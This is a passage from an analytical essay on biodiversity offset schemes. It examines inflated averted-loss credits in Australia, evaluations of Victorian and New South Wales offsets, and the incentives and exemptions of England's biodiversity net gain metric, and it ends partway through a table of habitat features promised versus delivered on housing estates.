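In *Improving averted loss estimates for better biodiversity outcomes from offset exchanges*, Maseyk, Maron and colleagues (2020) write the gain from protecting a site as A(P₀ − P₁), where A is the site's area, P₀ is its probability of loss without the offset and P₁ is its probability of loss with the offset. When protection is completely effective, P₁ is zero and the gain is A × P₀.

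Schemes often start from an annual rate of loss, r. If a fraction r of the remaining vegetation disappears each year, a fraction 1 − r survives the first year, (1 − r)² survives the second, and (1 − r)^T survives T years. The rest is what protection saves:

averted-loss credit = A(1 − (1 − r)^T)

Suppose a landowner protects 100 hectares for 20 years. At an assumed loss rate of 2% a year without protection, about 67 hectares would have survived anyway (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67), so the landowner earns credit for saving about 33. If the true rate is 0.2%, about 96 hectares would have survived, and protection saves about 4. A developer who uses the credit to clear 33 hectares has offset the loss on paper, but the region has lost about 29 hectares more than it would have without the trade. To make up the loss at the true rate, the developer would have to protect roughly 840 hectares.

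The saving is also slow. Even at 2% a year, protection saves only about 10 of the 33 hectares in the first five years, whereas the developer may clear all 33 in a week.

A true rate well below 2% is realistic for Australia. Maseyk and colleagues calculated the average annual loss of forest cover in each local government area from satellite data for 2005 to 2014. The highest was below 1%, which in the example would justify about 18 hectares of credit. Australian offset schemes assumed considerably higher rates than those observed.

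Some of the overestimates may be honest mistakes. People who fear losing a rare habitat tend to exaggerate the chance of losing it, and a recent development nearby makes another seem more likely than it is. Assessors also count threats they should leave out, such as a housing estate whose builder would have to provide an offset anyway. Protecting a wood from that estate produces no net gain, because the builder would have balanced the loss somewhere else.

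Developers profit from other overestimates, because a higher assumed risk lets them protect less land. Maseyk and colleagues warn that requiring evidence about a particular site could even encourage people to create threats. A landowner might announce plans to develop a wood solely to collect more credit for not doing so, which would be another cobra effect.

Their remedy is to start from recent loss rates at similar sites and to require public evidence for any higher rate. A calculator that researchers built for New Zealand's Department of Conservation is stricter, because it assumes that sites would stay as they are and gives no credit for averted loss. That removes the incentive to exaggerate expected losses, but it also gives no credit to someone who saves a wood that would otherwise have been cleared.

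*Evaluation of averted loss gains under Victorian biodiversity offset policy* (2024) compared official forecasts with plausible alternatives in five exchanges that Victoria permitted in 2019 and 2020. The forecasts probably overestimated the gains from averted loss by a factor of 3 to 240. Even a threefold overestimate means that two-thirds of the claimed gain would not occur. If errors of this size ran through the whole scheme, up to 86% of the offsets that developers bought would fail to compensate for the damage. The study makes this figure conditional because five exchanges are a small sample. An earlier master's thesis by O'Brien, *Critical review of assumptions of gains in biodiversity under Victorian offsetting policy* (2020), reached a similar conclusion about two Victorian cases, where the assumptions behind the gains were neither fully explicit nor supported by data.

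### Ten years of Victorian offsets

These studies examine forecasts. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues instead examined outcomes, using the first offsets in Victoria old enough to have completed their ten-year management agreements. Landowners had registered these offsets between 2006 and 2008 on 196 parcels of land covering 3,203 hectares. The researchers used yearly satellite maps to measure how much of each parcel had woody vegetation.

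They analysed two groups of offsets separately. Avoided-loss offsets, which covered 2,702 hectares (84% of the total), were parcels with woody vegetation on more than 95% of their area in 2008. These parcels had little room for more woody vegetation, so they could help mainly by preventing losses. The other 501 hectares were regeneration offsets, where trees and shrubs could still spread.

To estimate what would have happened without the scheme, the researchers compared the offsets with two other groups of parcels. For the first, they started with 364,290 parcels that never joined and selected those that resembled the offsets in rainfall, slope, soil, existing tree cover, distance from roads and other physical and economic features. This common method cannot match the owners, and people who volunteer for a conservation scheme may already care for their land unusually well. The second group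 was therefore 202 parcels whose owners joined later, between 2017 and 2019. Those owners had also volunteered, so they were probably more like the early participants, though their land resembled the offsets less closely than the matched parcels did.

Neither comparison detected any benefit from the avoided-loss offsets. Between 2008 and 2018, woody cover rose by an average of 0.2 percentage points on the offsets and fell by 1.3 points on the matched parcels, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The offsets barely differed from the later participants' sites. If the gap with the matched parcels were real and applied evenly to all 2,702 hectares, it would amount to about 40 hectares of woody cover over ten years. Most of the vegetation was not in danger. About 70% of the avoided-loss sites, including those of the later participants, lost no woodland in any year.

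Regeneration offsets looked better at first. For these, the researchers measured how much the trend in woody cover changed after 2008 and subtracted the change in trend on the comparison land.

| Comparison land | Extra woody vegetation over ten years (95% interval) | Without one burned property |
|---|---|---|
| Matched parcels that never joined | 138 ha (95 to 180) | 120 ha (78 to 163) |
| Parcels that joined in 2017–2019 | 74 ha (19 to 97) | No significant gain (−8 to 70) |

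The burned property held 12 of the early offsets, all of which burned in the Black Saturday bushfires of 2009. Woody plants can recover quickly after a fire, and the regrowth appears in satellite data as a rising trend whether or not the owner did any offset work. Much of the apparent success came from this one owner's land, and without it the second comparison no longer shows a clear gain. The interval still runs up to 70 hectares, so the result is only weak evidence that regeneration offsets achieved nothing.

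Self-selection by landowners would explain the smaller gain in the second comparison. Someone who loves the bush on their farm loses little by promising not to clear it, so they will accept a lower payment than a neighbour who was about to bring in cattle. The money then goes to the landowners whose behaviour it changes least. Interviews with Australian landowners support this explanation, since many said they had joined for reasons other than money.

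The data fit other explanations too. The later participants had smaller parcels in different districts and started with less tree cover. They might also have let vegetation grow back before they joined, because intact vegetation earns more credits. In that case the scheme would have improved the comparison land as well, and the second method would understate the scheme's effect.

Woody cover on the offsets rose during the study, but vegetation was recovering across Victoria after a long drought ended in 2010. A before-and-after comparison of the offsets alone would have credited the scheme with growth caused by the rain.

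The satellites also could not reliably assess understorey, weeds, litter and logs, which account for half the points in a habitat score, and the study did not cover grassland. Landowners sent the state annual reports, but the rules did not require anyone to rescore a site's condition, so the offsets might have improved in ways that nobody recorded. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues doubt that unrecorded gains would make the policy effective, because other research suggests that this kind of management usually improves condition only slightly.

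The researchers could not calculate the net change in vegetation because Victoria published no record of the clearing that these particular offsets were meant to compensate for. One government document reported 245 hectares of clearing in a single year, and another reported permits for 774 hectares over three later years. Both figures include grassland. Across all the researchers' methods, the estimated gain from three years of offsets was between 0 and 180 hectares of woody vegetation, so a net gain seems unlikely.

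The Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Offsetting Native Vegetation Loss on Private Land* (2022) concluded that Victoria was not achieving its objective of no net loss on private land. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues report that the audit attributed most of the decline to illegal clearing. Even a perfect credit system would not compensate for that part of the loss, because nobody provides offsets for illegal clearing.

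### New South Wales and the 146-year wait

In *Outcomes from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting* (2018), Gibbons, Macintosh and colleagues studied a New South Wales policy meant to prevent broad-scale clearing unless it improved or maintained environmental values. Over ten years, the state approved the clearing of 21,928 hectares and obtained 83,459 hectares of offsets. The offsets covered nearly four times the cleared area, but averted loss accounted for 82% of them by area. Gibbons and colleagues estimated that the area of native vegetation would take 146 years to break even.

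The delay comes from the assumed rate of loss. *Lessons from 10 years of biodiversity offsetting in New South Wales* (Gibbons 2017), a talk on the study, reported that the policy had assumed a loss of 0.50% a year, when the actual rate was 0.13%. At the actual rate, the roughly 68,000 hectares of averted-loss offsets would save about 90 hectares in the first year, rather than about 340. Gibbons also asked whether a government that promises no net loss may assume continued loss from development when it calculates the credits. If the promise holds, that part of the threat should not exist.

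The 146-year figure is rough. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues call the study the most robust evaluation of such a policy before their own, but note that it used the long-term deforestation rate for a whole region. The offset sites may have been more likely to be cleared than average, or less likely if their owners chose to take part, as in Victoria.

Gibbons and colleagues found predicted net gains in 10 of the 14 attributes that assessors used to score habitat quality. The gains came from features that are fairly easy to restore, such as tree seedlings, while the losses included mature trees, which are harder to restore. A formula that adds these gains and losses together can show an improvement while old trees disappear, as on the invented farm. Gibbons recommended that regulators count and trade such attributes separately, so that a developer who removes old trees could not make up for the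 loss with seedlings.

Developers also tended to clear flat, fertile land in districts with little vegetation left, while their offsets tended to be on steeper, less fertile land in districts with more. Gibbons argued that this is bad for mobile animals such as birds, because a hectare of habitat matters more to them where little remains. It also adds to an existing bias, since nature reserves are already mostly on steep, infertile land.

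An offset scheme could still help by making damage expensive, but Gibbons and colleagues found no significant change in the long-term rate of deforestation after offsetting began. A strong deterrent should have produced a visible drop. However, the finding concerns one policy in one state, and clearing might have accelerated without the policy.

### Gains that never catch up

In 2017 New South Wales replaced this policy with a scheme that still gives credit for avoided decline. *A quantitative framework for evaluating the impact of biodiversity* explains that a site losing species to weeds or climate change can earn credits for the losses that management prevents. Vegetation in good condition can earn more credits through a "security benefit score" if its owner has no existing duty to conserve it.

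*Five years of offsetting native vegetation* (Gordon, Curtsdotter and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,395 assessments of development and offset sites from 2017 to 2023. The average offset was 4.9 times the area of the development, and some were more than 20 times as large. The patches developers cleared tended to be smaller and in poorer condition than the ones they protected. Active restoration, such as planting, made up less than 20% of the offset area and 7% of the credits. Most offsets relied on removing threats from vegetation in moderate condition and letting it recover.

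The data were too poor to establish whether individual trades achieved no net loss. Gordon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the programme as a whole is unlikely to achieve it, and part of their argument holds even if the forecasts are accurate. Development destroys vegetation immediately and permanently, while the expected compensating gains build up over 20 years.

Suppose developers destroy 100 units a year, and each year's offsets deliver 100 units in equal steps over the next 20 years. After one year the state has lost 100 units and gained 5. The deficit grows for two decades until it reaches about 1,000 units, or ten years' worth of clearing. It then stays constant because each year's gains match that year's losses. It closes only when development stops, and it grows if development speeds up. The state always has less vegetation than it would have had without the trades, even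 though every trade eventually balances.

A regulator could avoid this by requiring gains before losses, as American mitigation banks do in principle. An offset that protects existing vegetation cannot easily meet that requirement, because its gains are by definition future losses averted.

The delay also affects evaluations of offset schemes. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* modelled a landscape with offsets and measured the results against a fixed starting point. After 100 years, the offsets achieved no net loss in every version of the model. After 50 years, the same policy showed a net loss if biodiversity was declining for other reasons and a net gain if it was increasing. An evaluation done halfway through may therefore mostly measure the background trend.

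### A market with too few sellers

In New South Wales, many developments have gone ahead before anyone found an offset. The Audit Office of NSW's *Effectiveness of the Biodiversity Offsets Scheme* (2022) described a market with 1,394 types of ecosystem credit, sorted into 364 trading groups, and 867 types of credit for individual species. Narrow categories are good for ecology, because a developer who destroys one parrot's habitat must pay for habitat for the same parrot. But they leave few sellers in each category. Nobody had ever traded 97% of the species credits, and existing supply could not meet 96% of the demand for them.

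Developers could also pay into a fund and hand their obligation to a public body, the Biodiversity Conservation Trust, which would look for credits later. By May 2022 about 340 developers had paid in roughly A$90 million, while fewer than 27 had met their obligations by buying credits generated under the new scheme. The Trust had fulfilled only 20% of the obligations it had taken on. In the other cases the developer was free to build, although the 20-year wait for gains had not begun.

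The price of this option was probably too low. The government had not updated the official calculator developers used for two years because there were so few sales. Landowners had less reason to create credits because a developer could always pay the cheaper official price instead. The Audit Office of NSW warned that the fund might run short of money to buy matching credits. The rules let the Trust use less closely matched measures, although every obligation it had fulfilled so far had been like for like.

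The Trust also had conflicting roles. It helped landowners set up sites that produced credits, and it bought credits to meet its own obligations, so it had reason to favour the sites it needed over those the market needed. The government also could not easily tell whether the scheme was working. It had collected no ecological data from older sites before moving them into the new scheme, and the Trust began requiring ecological monitoring at new sites only in March 2021. According to the environment department, the "no net loss" standard in its assessment method did not apply to the scheme as a whole.

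### Reforms up to late 2026

The state accepted some of these criticisms quickly. In August 2022 the environment minister approved a new way of charging developers to replace the calculator, and the department planned to take over from the Trust in setting up credit sites. In November 2024 the state parliament amended the law governing the scheme and set a goal of moving from no net loss to "net positive" outcomes over time. That goal alone does not shorten the 20 years that gains take to arrive.

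The federal government runs a separate offset system for nationally protected species and places. In *Defending the Unburnt* (2022), the Environmental Defenders Office, a legal centre that campaigns for stronger protection, criticised the federal policy in force since 2012 because it was not written into law, did not guarantee that offset sites would stay protected, and gave little guidance on avoiding damage first. Maseyk and colleagues found that users of the federal calculator had to enter a site's risk of loss without any rule for estimating it, so the number that most affected the credit was largely up to them.

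The Environmental Defenders Office wanted a binding national standard that would require offsets to be additional, permanent and like-for-like. In November 2025 the federal parliament passed a reform that provides for national environmental standards and replaces no net loss with a net gain test. It also lets some developers pay a restoration contribution instead of arranging an offset, an approach that had left New South Wales with a large backlog. New standards had appeared by August 2026, when The Point's *‘Historic’ environmental standards slammed as ‘vague’ and ‘toothless’* reported critics' objections.

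## England's biodiversity metric: what the score rewards and what it misses

England's metric avoids one problem of the Australian schemes because it gives no credit for averted loss. A landowner who keeps a meadow as it is gains no units to sell, and has to create or improve habitat to earn them. But developers usually claim the units before the new habitat has matured, so the metric has to include a value for habitat that is still only promised. It does this with risk multipliers, which strongly affect which kinds of habitat are worth promising.

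Since February 2024, most new developments in England have had to deliver a biodiversity net gain of at least 10% and maintain it for at least 30 years. A developer can create habitat on the building site, buy units from a landowner elsewhere or, as a last resort, buy credits from the government.

### From habitat to units

The formula comes from Defra's *Statutory biodiversity metric (including small sites)* (2023), which the environment department laid before Parliament. For existing habitat:

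biodiversity units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

For habitat that a developer promises to create, the assessor also multiplies the score by factors for difficulty and time, and by a factor for distance if the habitat is outside the development site.

| Factor | Values | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Hectares | Size of the habitat |
| Distinctiveness | 2 (low), 4, 6 or 8 (very high); 0 for sealed ground | Rarity and conservation value of the habitat type |
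| Condition | 1 (poor), 2 (moderate) or 3 (good) | Quality compared with the best state of that type |
| Strategic significance | 1 to 1.15 | Fit with the local plan for nature |
| Difficulty | 1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0.1 | Chance that the work fails |
| Time | 0.965 for each year of waiting, down to 0.32 | Delay before the habitat reaches its target condition |
| Distance | 1, 0.75 or 0.5 | Remoteness from the damage |

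Distinctiveness depends only on the type of habitat. The assessor identifies the type, and the software supplies the score. The assessor judges condition using a checklist for that type. Many small developments use a simplified version of the metric that sets condition automatically, usually at moderate.

Unlike the habitat hectare, the English unit ranks habitat types against one another, so a hectare of lowland meadow in good condition (8 × 3 = 24 units) equals twelve hectares of cropland. Trading rules limit such exchanges. A developer who destroys habitat of high distinctiveness must replace it with the same type. Medium-distinctiveness habitat can be replaced with another medium habitat in the same broad group or anything of higher distinctiveness. Low-distinctiveness habitat can be replaced with anything of equal or higher distinctiveness. The rules apply only until gains balance losses,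 so the extra 10% can come from any type. Hedgerows and watercourses have separate units, and irreplaceable habitats such as ancient woodland fall outside the calculation.

The time factor takes 3.5% off the value for each year of waiting. The British Treasury recommends this rate for discounting future benefits in general, not as an estimate of what wildlife loses by waiting. Habitat that takes ten years to mature keeps 70% of its value, and habitat that takes thirty years keeps 34%. A difficulty factor of 0.33 means the developer has to promise about three hectares to get credit for one.

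### Two uses for a hectare of cropland

Suppose a farmer has one hectare of cereals, worth 2 units. The farmer could turn it into "other neutral grassland", a broad category for fairly varied grassland that is neither strongly acid nor chalky. Another option is to plant lowland mixed deciduous woodland, a native type that the government lists as a conservation priority.

| | Other neutral grassland, good condition | Lowland mixed deciduous woodland, moderate condition |
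|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness × condition | 4 × 3 = 12 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Difficulty | × 1 | × 0.33 |
| Time | × 0.700 (10 years) | × 0.490 or less (20 years or more) |
| Units credited | 8.4 | 1.94 or less |
| Change from cropland | +6.4 | −0.06 or worse |

Either habitat would score 12 units once established, so the difference in credit comes entirely from the risk multipliers. The farmer who creates grassland has 6.4 units to sell, while the one who plants the wood ends up with fewer units than the cereals had.

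*An influential biodiversity market may not direct investment toward habitats* (Miles, Duffus and colleagues, 2025) confirms that this woodland conversion loses units. If the wood needs more than thirty years to reach moderate condition, it scores only 1.27. Aiming for poor condition instead doesn't help, because that scores 1.98 even before any discount for time. If the local plan for nature calls for woodland there, the farmer gets 15% more units, but the score rises above 2 only if the wood reaches moderate condition within 23 years.

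Defra has corrected the calculation software several times, but *Statutory biodiversity metric tools and guides* lists no changes to these two habitats' creation scores up to July 2025. Under the June 2026 edition of Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), however, assessors must enter new woodland under a general category, such as "other woodland, broadleaved", unless it replaces lost woodland of high distinctiveness. That category has medium distinctiveness and no difficulty penalty. A wood in moderate condition on the farmer's field would then earn at least 2.56 units, however slowly it grew, but still less than the 8.4 for grassland. The farmer can therefore gain something by planting trees, but earns nothing extra for trying to grow the richer kind of wood.

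### Rare habitats and easy ones

Miles and colleagues did this calculation for nearly every habitat that a landowner could feasibly create. They started from cropland and from "modified grassland" in poor condition, the species-poor grass typical of farm pasture. Together these made up 53% of the habitat on development sites in six councils that adopted net gain early. With 46 target habitats in up to three conditions each, there were 131 possible outcomes from each starting point.

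Converting cropland lost units in 54 of the 131 outcomes, and 49 of those 54 would have gained units without the difficulty and time multipliers. Converting modified grassland lost units in 45 outcomes, 42 of them because of the multipliers. Conversions to grassland and scrub gained units more often than conversions to woodland and wetland. Habitats of high or very high distinctiveness were more common among the losses than among the gains.

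The pattern arises because rare habitats tend to be hard to create. Moving from medium to very high distinctiveness doubles the score, but the difficulty factor can cut it by two-thirds or nine-tenths. Defra's values give the following credits for one hectare of new habitat in good condition, assuming the land is suitable.

| New habitat | Units once established | Units credited when promised |
|---|---|---|
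| Other neutral grassland | 12 | 8.4 |
| Mixed scrub | 12 | 8.4 |
| Reedbed | 18 | 7.9 |
| Modified grassland | 6 | 4.7 |
| Lowland meadow | 24 | 4.6 |
| Lowland calcareous grassland | 18 | 2.9 |
| Lowland raised bog | 24 | 0.8 |

A landowner therefore scores slightly lower for promising a lowland meadow, one of the rarest English grasslands, than for promising ordinary farm grass in good condition. Reedbeds are an exception among the wetlands because they are only moderately difficult to create and mature in twelve years.

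Unit counts are not enough to predict what a landowner will do. Miles and colleagues could not calculate profits because prices were not public. They also treated all 131 outcomes alike, although some are much cheaper or more practical than others. A meadow unit might sell for several times as much as a unit of neutral grassland. The trading rules should create some demand for rare units, because a developer who destroys a rare habitat has to buy units of the same kind. But if the metric deters such damage, few developers will need those units, and a landowner who creates a meadow may have to compete with sellers of cheap grassland units.

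Starting work before selling the units helps somewhat, because the metric then discounts for a shorter wait. Of the 54 conversions from cropland that lose units, 17 would gain them with a one-year head start and 30 with a five-year head start. Woodlands and wetlands would still be less likely to gain units than grasslands and scrub, and the landowner would have to pay for years of work without knowing whether anybody would buy the units.

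A planning authority can also allow an exception where a site has ideal soil or water conditions and an expert team faces a negligible risk of failure. Defra says this applies only to exceptional projects, such as creating heathland, restoring a river's bends or restoring natural processes on a large scale. A farmer whose chalky field would suit calcareous grassland normally gets the same penalty as one whose soil is much less suitable.

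Whether the tilt towards grassland defeats the government's aims depends on the aim. England has a legal target to create or restore 500,000 hectares of wildlife-rich habitat outside protected areas by 2042. The list of qualifying habitats is broad enough to include good neutral grassland, and Miles and colleagues found that qualifying habitats were slightly more common among the gains than among the losses. They found no significant difference for the narrower official list of priority habitats, and a clear mismatch only for the habitats with the highest distinctiveness scores. Good neutral grassland is also a real improvement on a field of cereals, so the criticism is mainly that the same money might have achieved more.

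### How the multipliers deter damage

The multipliers that discourage a farmer from planting a rare wood also discourage a developer from felling one. Suppose the wood in the example somehow grows anyway. Once it reaches moderate condition, its distinctiveness and condition give it 12 units, with no discount, because an existing wood involves no risk of failure and no wait. A developer who fells it has to supply at least 12 units of the same woodland. At 1.94 units a hectare, this takes more than six hectares of new planting, and at 1.27 it takes more than nine. The developer also has to make up for the cropland under the new trees. (Improving existing woodland of the same type is allowed too, but Defra warns that relying on this alone reduces the total area of woodland.)

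This difference in treatment is reasonable. A mature wood is more valuable than a promise of one, and without the discounts a developer could swap one for the other hectare for hectare. A builder choosing between two sites therefore has a strong financial reason to choose the cereal field. Defra's guidance also tells developers to avoid habitats of very high distinctiveness, because adequate compensation for their loss isn't always possible.

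Miles and colleagues conclude that the incentive to avoid damage works well. They cite earlier findings by Zu Ermgassen and colleagues and by Rampling and colleagues that developers in early-adopting councils mostly cleared cropland and degraded pasture and left better habitats alone. These findings fit the conclusion but do not show how much of the avoidance the metric caused, because farmland is abundant and usually easy to build on, and planning policy already protected many of the best sites. To isolate the metric's effect, researchers would have to compare similar developers' choices with and without it.

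### What developers and landowners have promised

The habitats people choose look much like the ones the arithmetic favours. In the six early councils, Rampling and colleagues found that "other neutral grassland" was the habitat most often delivered. Miles and colleagues report that *Early outcomes of England's new biodiversity offset market* (Duffus, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025), a study of the market in off-site units, found that the same grassland made up almost half of the promised area.

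The metric may not be the only reason for choosing neutral grassland. It is probably cheap to sow and suits many soils, and a housing developer may prefer it to a reedbed beside the gardens. Without cost figures, nobody can separate these influences from the effect of the units. But they all favour neutral grassland, and the formula does little to counteract them.

The off-site market is also small. Miles and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that it will supply fewer than 10% of habitats, with developers creating the rest on their own sites. A landowner with a large field is better placed to grow a wood or a wetland than a builder with a strip beside a car park. If the off-site market mostly produces grassland that developers could create themselves, it wastes much of that advantage.

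The formula also allows the total area of habitat to shrink. Suppose a developer builds over 2.9 hectares of cropland, leaves no habitat on the site and pays a nearby farmer to turn one hectare of cereals into good neutral grassland. The development destroys 5.8 units, and with the extra 10% the developer owes about 6.4, which the farmer's hectare supplies. The trade turns 3.9 hectares of open farmland into one hectare of better habitat and 2.9 hectares of buildings and tarmac. Defra acknowledges that the metric sets no minimum ratio between the areas lost and gained, and asks developers to maintain the extent of habitat where they can.

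This trade is good for nature only if a hectare of grassland is worth several hectares of cropland. Botanists might agree that it is, but the answer for other wildlife depends on whether the scores reflect what lives there.

### Plants, birds and beetles

In *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity*, Duffus, Atkins and colleagues (2025) tested the scores against the small animals that live on the ground. These animals move less than birds or butterflies, so a catch reflects the field where it was taken. The result also matters outside England because organisations have developed versions of the metric for Singapore, Sweden, the United States, Saudi Arabia, the Netherlands and India.

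The researchers scored patches of grassland and some arable land in southern England by the official method, then set pitfall traps, which are cups sunk into the soil that catch whatever walks in. In 2022 they sampled 14 patches for four weeks in late summer and identified the ground beetles by species. In 2023 they sampled 22 other patches, covering a wider range of habitats that included lowland meadows, for a week each in May, June and August. That year they used a better trap and identified species from DNA in the catch.

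The researchers compared each patch's catch with its score, which is its distinctiveness multiplied by its condition, and found no reliable relationship in either year. The number of animals did not rise significantly with the score in any month, although it came close in May 2023 (p = 0.06). The number of ground beetle species in 2022 and the number of all ground-living species in 2023 did not rise significantly either, and the same was true of spiders, rove beetles and springtails taken separately. Patches of the same type and condition often held very different communities. The seven nationally scarce species recorded turned up about as often in low-scoring patches as in high-scoring ones, but 13 records are too few to conclude much.

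The samples were small, and Duffus and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a weak relationship. In a simple comparison of 22 patches, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so the study would usually miss a true correlation of 0.3. They argue that a metric used to make decisions about individual sites should separate good sites from bad ones even in a small sample. That is fair, because the metric can score one grassland twelve times as high as another. The results are therefore better evidence against differences as large as the scores imply than against any link at all. The study also covered few habitats, and pitfall trap catches depend on how much animals move as well as how many there are.

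Marshall and colleagues (2024), cited by Duffus and colleagues, studied a wider range of habitats. They compared unit scores at 24 English sites with older measures of biodiversity, such as the numbers of species and threatened species. The scores correlated with the measures for plants but not with those for birds or butterflies. The link with plants is unsurprising because assessors use plants to identify the habitat type, and much of the condition checklist concerns vegetation. Birds may be a harsh test because many of them use far more land than one small patch, so the number in a field depends heavily on its surroundings.

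The metric takes little account of those surroundings. An earlier version had a multiplier for a site's connections to other habitats, but Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, removed it because users found it hard to apply. The factor for strategic significance does not replace it, because once a council area has a published nature plan, every existing habitat there gets the factor's lowest value. A poor grassland that links two good ones therefore scores no higher than an isolated one. The formula also omits the age of a site, although some invertebrates take many years to colonise new habitat.

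Still, there are good practical reasons to use habitat as a proxy for biodiversity. Duffus and colleagues found that the communities in their traps changed considerably between May and August, so a fair species survey needs several visits. Even with DNA analysis, they could match only about half of the genetic groups they kept for study to a named species. A developer who had to pay for such work on every field would face long delays, and an unscrupulous one might survey in the month with the fewest beetles to make a site look poorer in species. An ecologist can assess vegetation much more quickly, and an animal that depends on reedbeds cannot live where there are none.

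These are good reasons to measure habitat, but they do not show that the score can stand in for data on the animals. Defra describes the units as a proxy and tells users that the metric cannot replace expert advice. Duffus and colleagues recommend collecting species data alongside it, at least where decisions about a site depend on the result. They note that the government's 2025 planning bill proposed moving in the opposite direction.

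### Measuring badly and steering badly

The traps and the unit calculations reveal different faults, and a score can have either one without the other. A score is a poor measure if sites with the same score differ greatly in the things people care about, and a poor target if people who try to raise it produce something other than what its designers wanted.

Even if 8.4 units were exactly the expected value of one new hectare of neutral grassland, thousands of farmers could make the same calculation and all choose grassland, leaving the region with far too much of it and too few wetlands. The value of another hectare depends on how much of that habitat already exists nearby, but the formula doesn't lower the score as a habitat becomes common. Miles and colleagues point to evidence that landscapes with several habitats are more diverse and more stable than uniform ones, yet a landowner gets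 nothing extra for creating a mixture.

If a metric ignores beetles, but beetle-rich fields are scattered at random among low-scoring ones, developers will build on some of them only by chance. The harm is greater if the metric consistently undervalues a kind of place where invertebrates thrive. Developers look for low-scoring land because it is cheap to compensate for, so they will build more in those places.

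The condition checklist for grassland may contain an error of this kind. A site gets a lower score if scattered scrub or bare ground covers more than 5% of it, but according to Duffus and colleagues, both can support invertebrates that are absent from a uniform sward. The rule therefore undervalues some good sites. It also lets a landowner raise the score by clearing the scrub and letting grass cover the soil, which removes the places those invertebrates need. This is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because tidiness may accompany good management on some farms without making a grassland rich in species.

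American stream credits can also encourage the wrong repairs. According to Miles and colleagues, some rules let a project that removes a barrier claim credit for the entire area of stream it opens up. Such projects earn many more credits than other repairs with a similar benefit, so firms have reason to look for barriers to remove even where a stream mainly needs something else.

The two faults also need different remedies. To improve measurement, Duffus and colleagues suggest using finer habitat categories, including signs of quality that matter to animals, and accounting for connections between sites. These changes would not stop landowners from all choosing the easiest habitat. To prevent that, Miles and colleagues suggest using public money or subsidies for habitats that the market neglects, or awarding conservation contracts by auction. They would also relax the difficulty penalty where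 an expert confirms that the soil suits a rare habitat, as long as developers who destroy such habitat still have to replace it with a much larger area.

That condition is hard to meet with a single set of multipliers, because the same number determines both what a developer owes for felling a wood and what a farmer earns for planting one. A regulator could use a strict number for what developers owe and a more generous one for what farmers earn. Farmers would then have more reason to promise woods that never grow, so the regulator would need to hold back part of the payment until the trees were established.

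## England's net gain rule: exemptions, missing habitat and a shrinking scope

England's unit calculations help nature only if developers do them and then create the habitat they promised. Both conditions can fail without any change to the formula. Many developments never go through the calculations, and researchers who visited recent housing estates found much of the promised habitat missing. In 2026 the government also began to reduce the number of developments that have to comply.

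### Exempt by declaration

The most common exemption from the rule is called "de minimis", a legal phrase for things too small to matter. According to Inside Housing's *‘Higher than expected’*, a development qualifies if it affects less than 25 square metres of on-site habitat and no priority habitat. The exemption was meant for very small works, such as an accessibility ramp on existing paving.

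An applicant claims the exemption by stating a belief that it applies. Box (2026), in *Biodiversity Net Gain at a crossroads*, notes that the claim requires no evidence, habitat plan or metric calculation, while a developer who complies has to provide extensive documents. A false claim saves the developer the cost of the paperwork and the biodiversity units, and the council has no habitat survey to check it against.

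Box, of the environmental coalition Wildlife and Countryside Link, reports that 69,500 of the 80,400 applications approved in the rule's first year (86%) claimed an exemption. More than half of all applications used de minimis, as did about 35% of developments on sites larger than half a hectare, an area 200 times the amount of habitat the exemption allows a development to affect. The consultancy eftec compiled the first-year data for Link and the Lifescape Project, a rewilding charity. The Wildlife Trusts' *Biodiversity Net Gain Exemptions Myth Busters* gives the same 86% for a larger group of 101,728 applications submitted between March 2024 and February 2025.

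Eftec's data came from the Planning Portal, a website for planning applications. TerraQuest, the company that runs the portal, published a lower figure of 75%, which excludes applications from householders to work on their own homes because these are automatically exempt. De minimis made up about three-quarters of the exemptions in TerraQuest's count, or roughly 56% of applications, which fits eftec's "more than half". But both counts rely on what applicants told the same website, so their agreement does not show that the claims were true.

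Eftec considers a minimal impact on a large site "not credible in more than a tiny number of exceptional circumstances". It gives three possible explanations: poor understanding, weak monitoring by councils, and some applicants gaming the rule by deliberately misreading the exemption.

Some large sites, however, have almost no habitat to lose. Buildings and tarmac score zero, so a company can redevelop a two-hectare car park without affecting even 25 square metres of habitat. The government defended the exemption with similar cases, including solar panels on an industrial roof, extra floors on a block of flats and a petrol station that becomes a charging station for electric cars. The Wildlife Trusts reply that these projects would owe nothing under the metric either, and that entering a zero takes about three minutes. This is a good argument for making everyone do the calculation, but it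 also implies that exemption claims for such projects are truthful, so an unknown part of the 35% must be legitimate. Comparing aerial photographs of a random sample of those sites before and after construction would give a much better estimate of how many claims were false.

The exemption for self-build homes provides another hint of gaming. Up to September 2024, applicants sought permission for an average of 89 more self-build units a month than in 2022 and 2023. TerraQuest suggested that people may have turned to other exemptions after a temporary one for small sites ended in April 2024. Some builders may have relabelled ordinary houses, although genuine self-builders also had a new reason to identify themselves. *Government confirms forthcoming changes to Biodiversity Net Gain rules*, from the ecologists' professional body CIEEM, describes the self-build exemption as "widely seen as abused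 and unworkable in practice". The government abolished it in August 2026.

The Wildlife Trusts estimate that the de minimis exemption lets developers build on nearly 14,000 hectares a year, about the area of Manchester, without measuring the damage. This figure is the total area of land, though the Trusts call it a loss of habitat. The land was never scored, so nobody knows how much was meadow and how much was already tarmac. Developers who falsely claim the exemption are behaving adversarially in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, and a better formula for scoring habitat would not stop them because they never use it.

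### What 42 estates had in place

In *Lost Nature*, Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite checked whether developers had kept earlier promises. Between June and August 2024 they visited 42 completed housing estates, with a total of 5,935 houses on 291 hectares, in five English planning authorities. For each estate they collected the planting schemes and management plans that were part of its planning permission. They walked every street, checked the trees in public spaces and looked for wildlife boxes on the houses. A dead tree scored 0, a sickly one 0.5 and a healthy one 1.

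| Feature | Promised | In place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponds | 36 | 25.5 | 71% |
| Trees | 4,654 | 2,820 | 61% |
| Hedges | 126 | 66 | 52% |
| Wildflower grasslands | 194 | 79 | 41% |
| Bird boxes | 447 | 114 | 26% |
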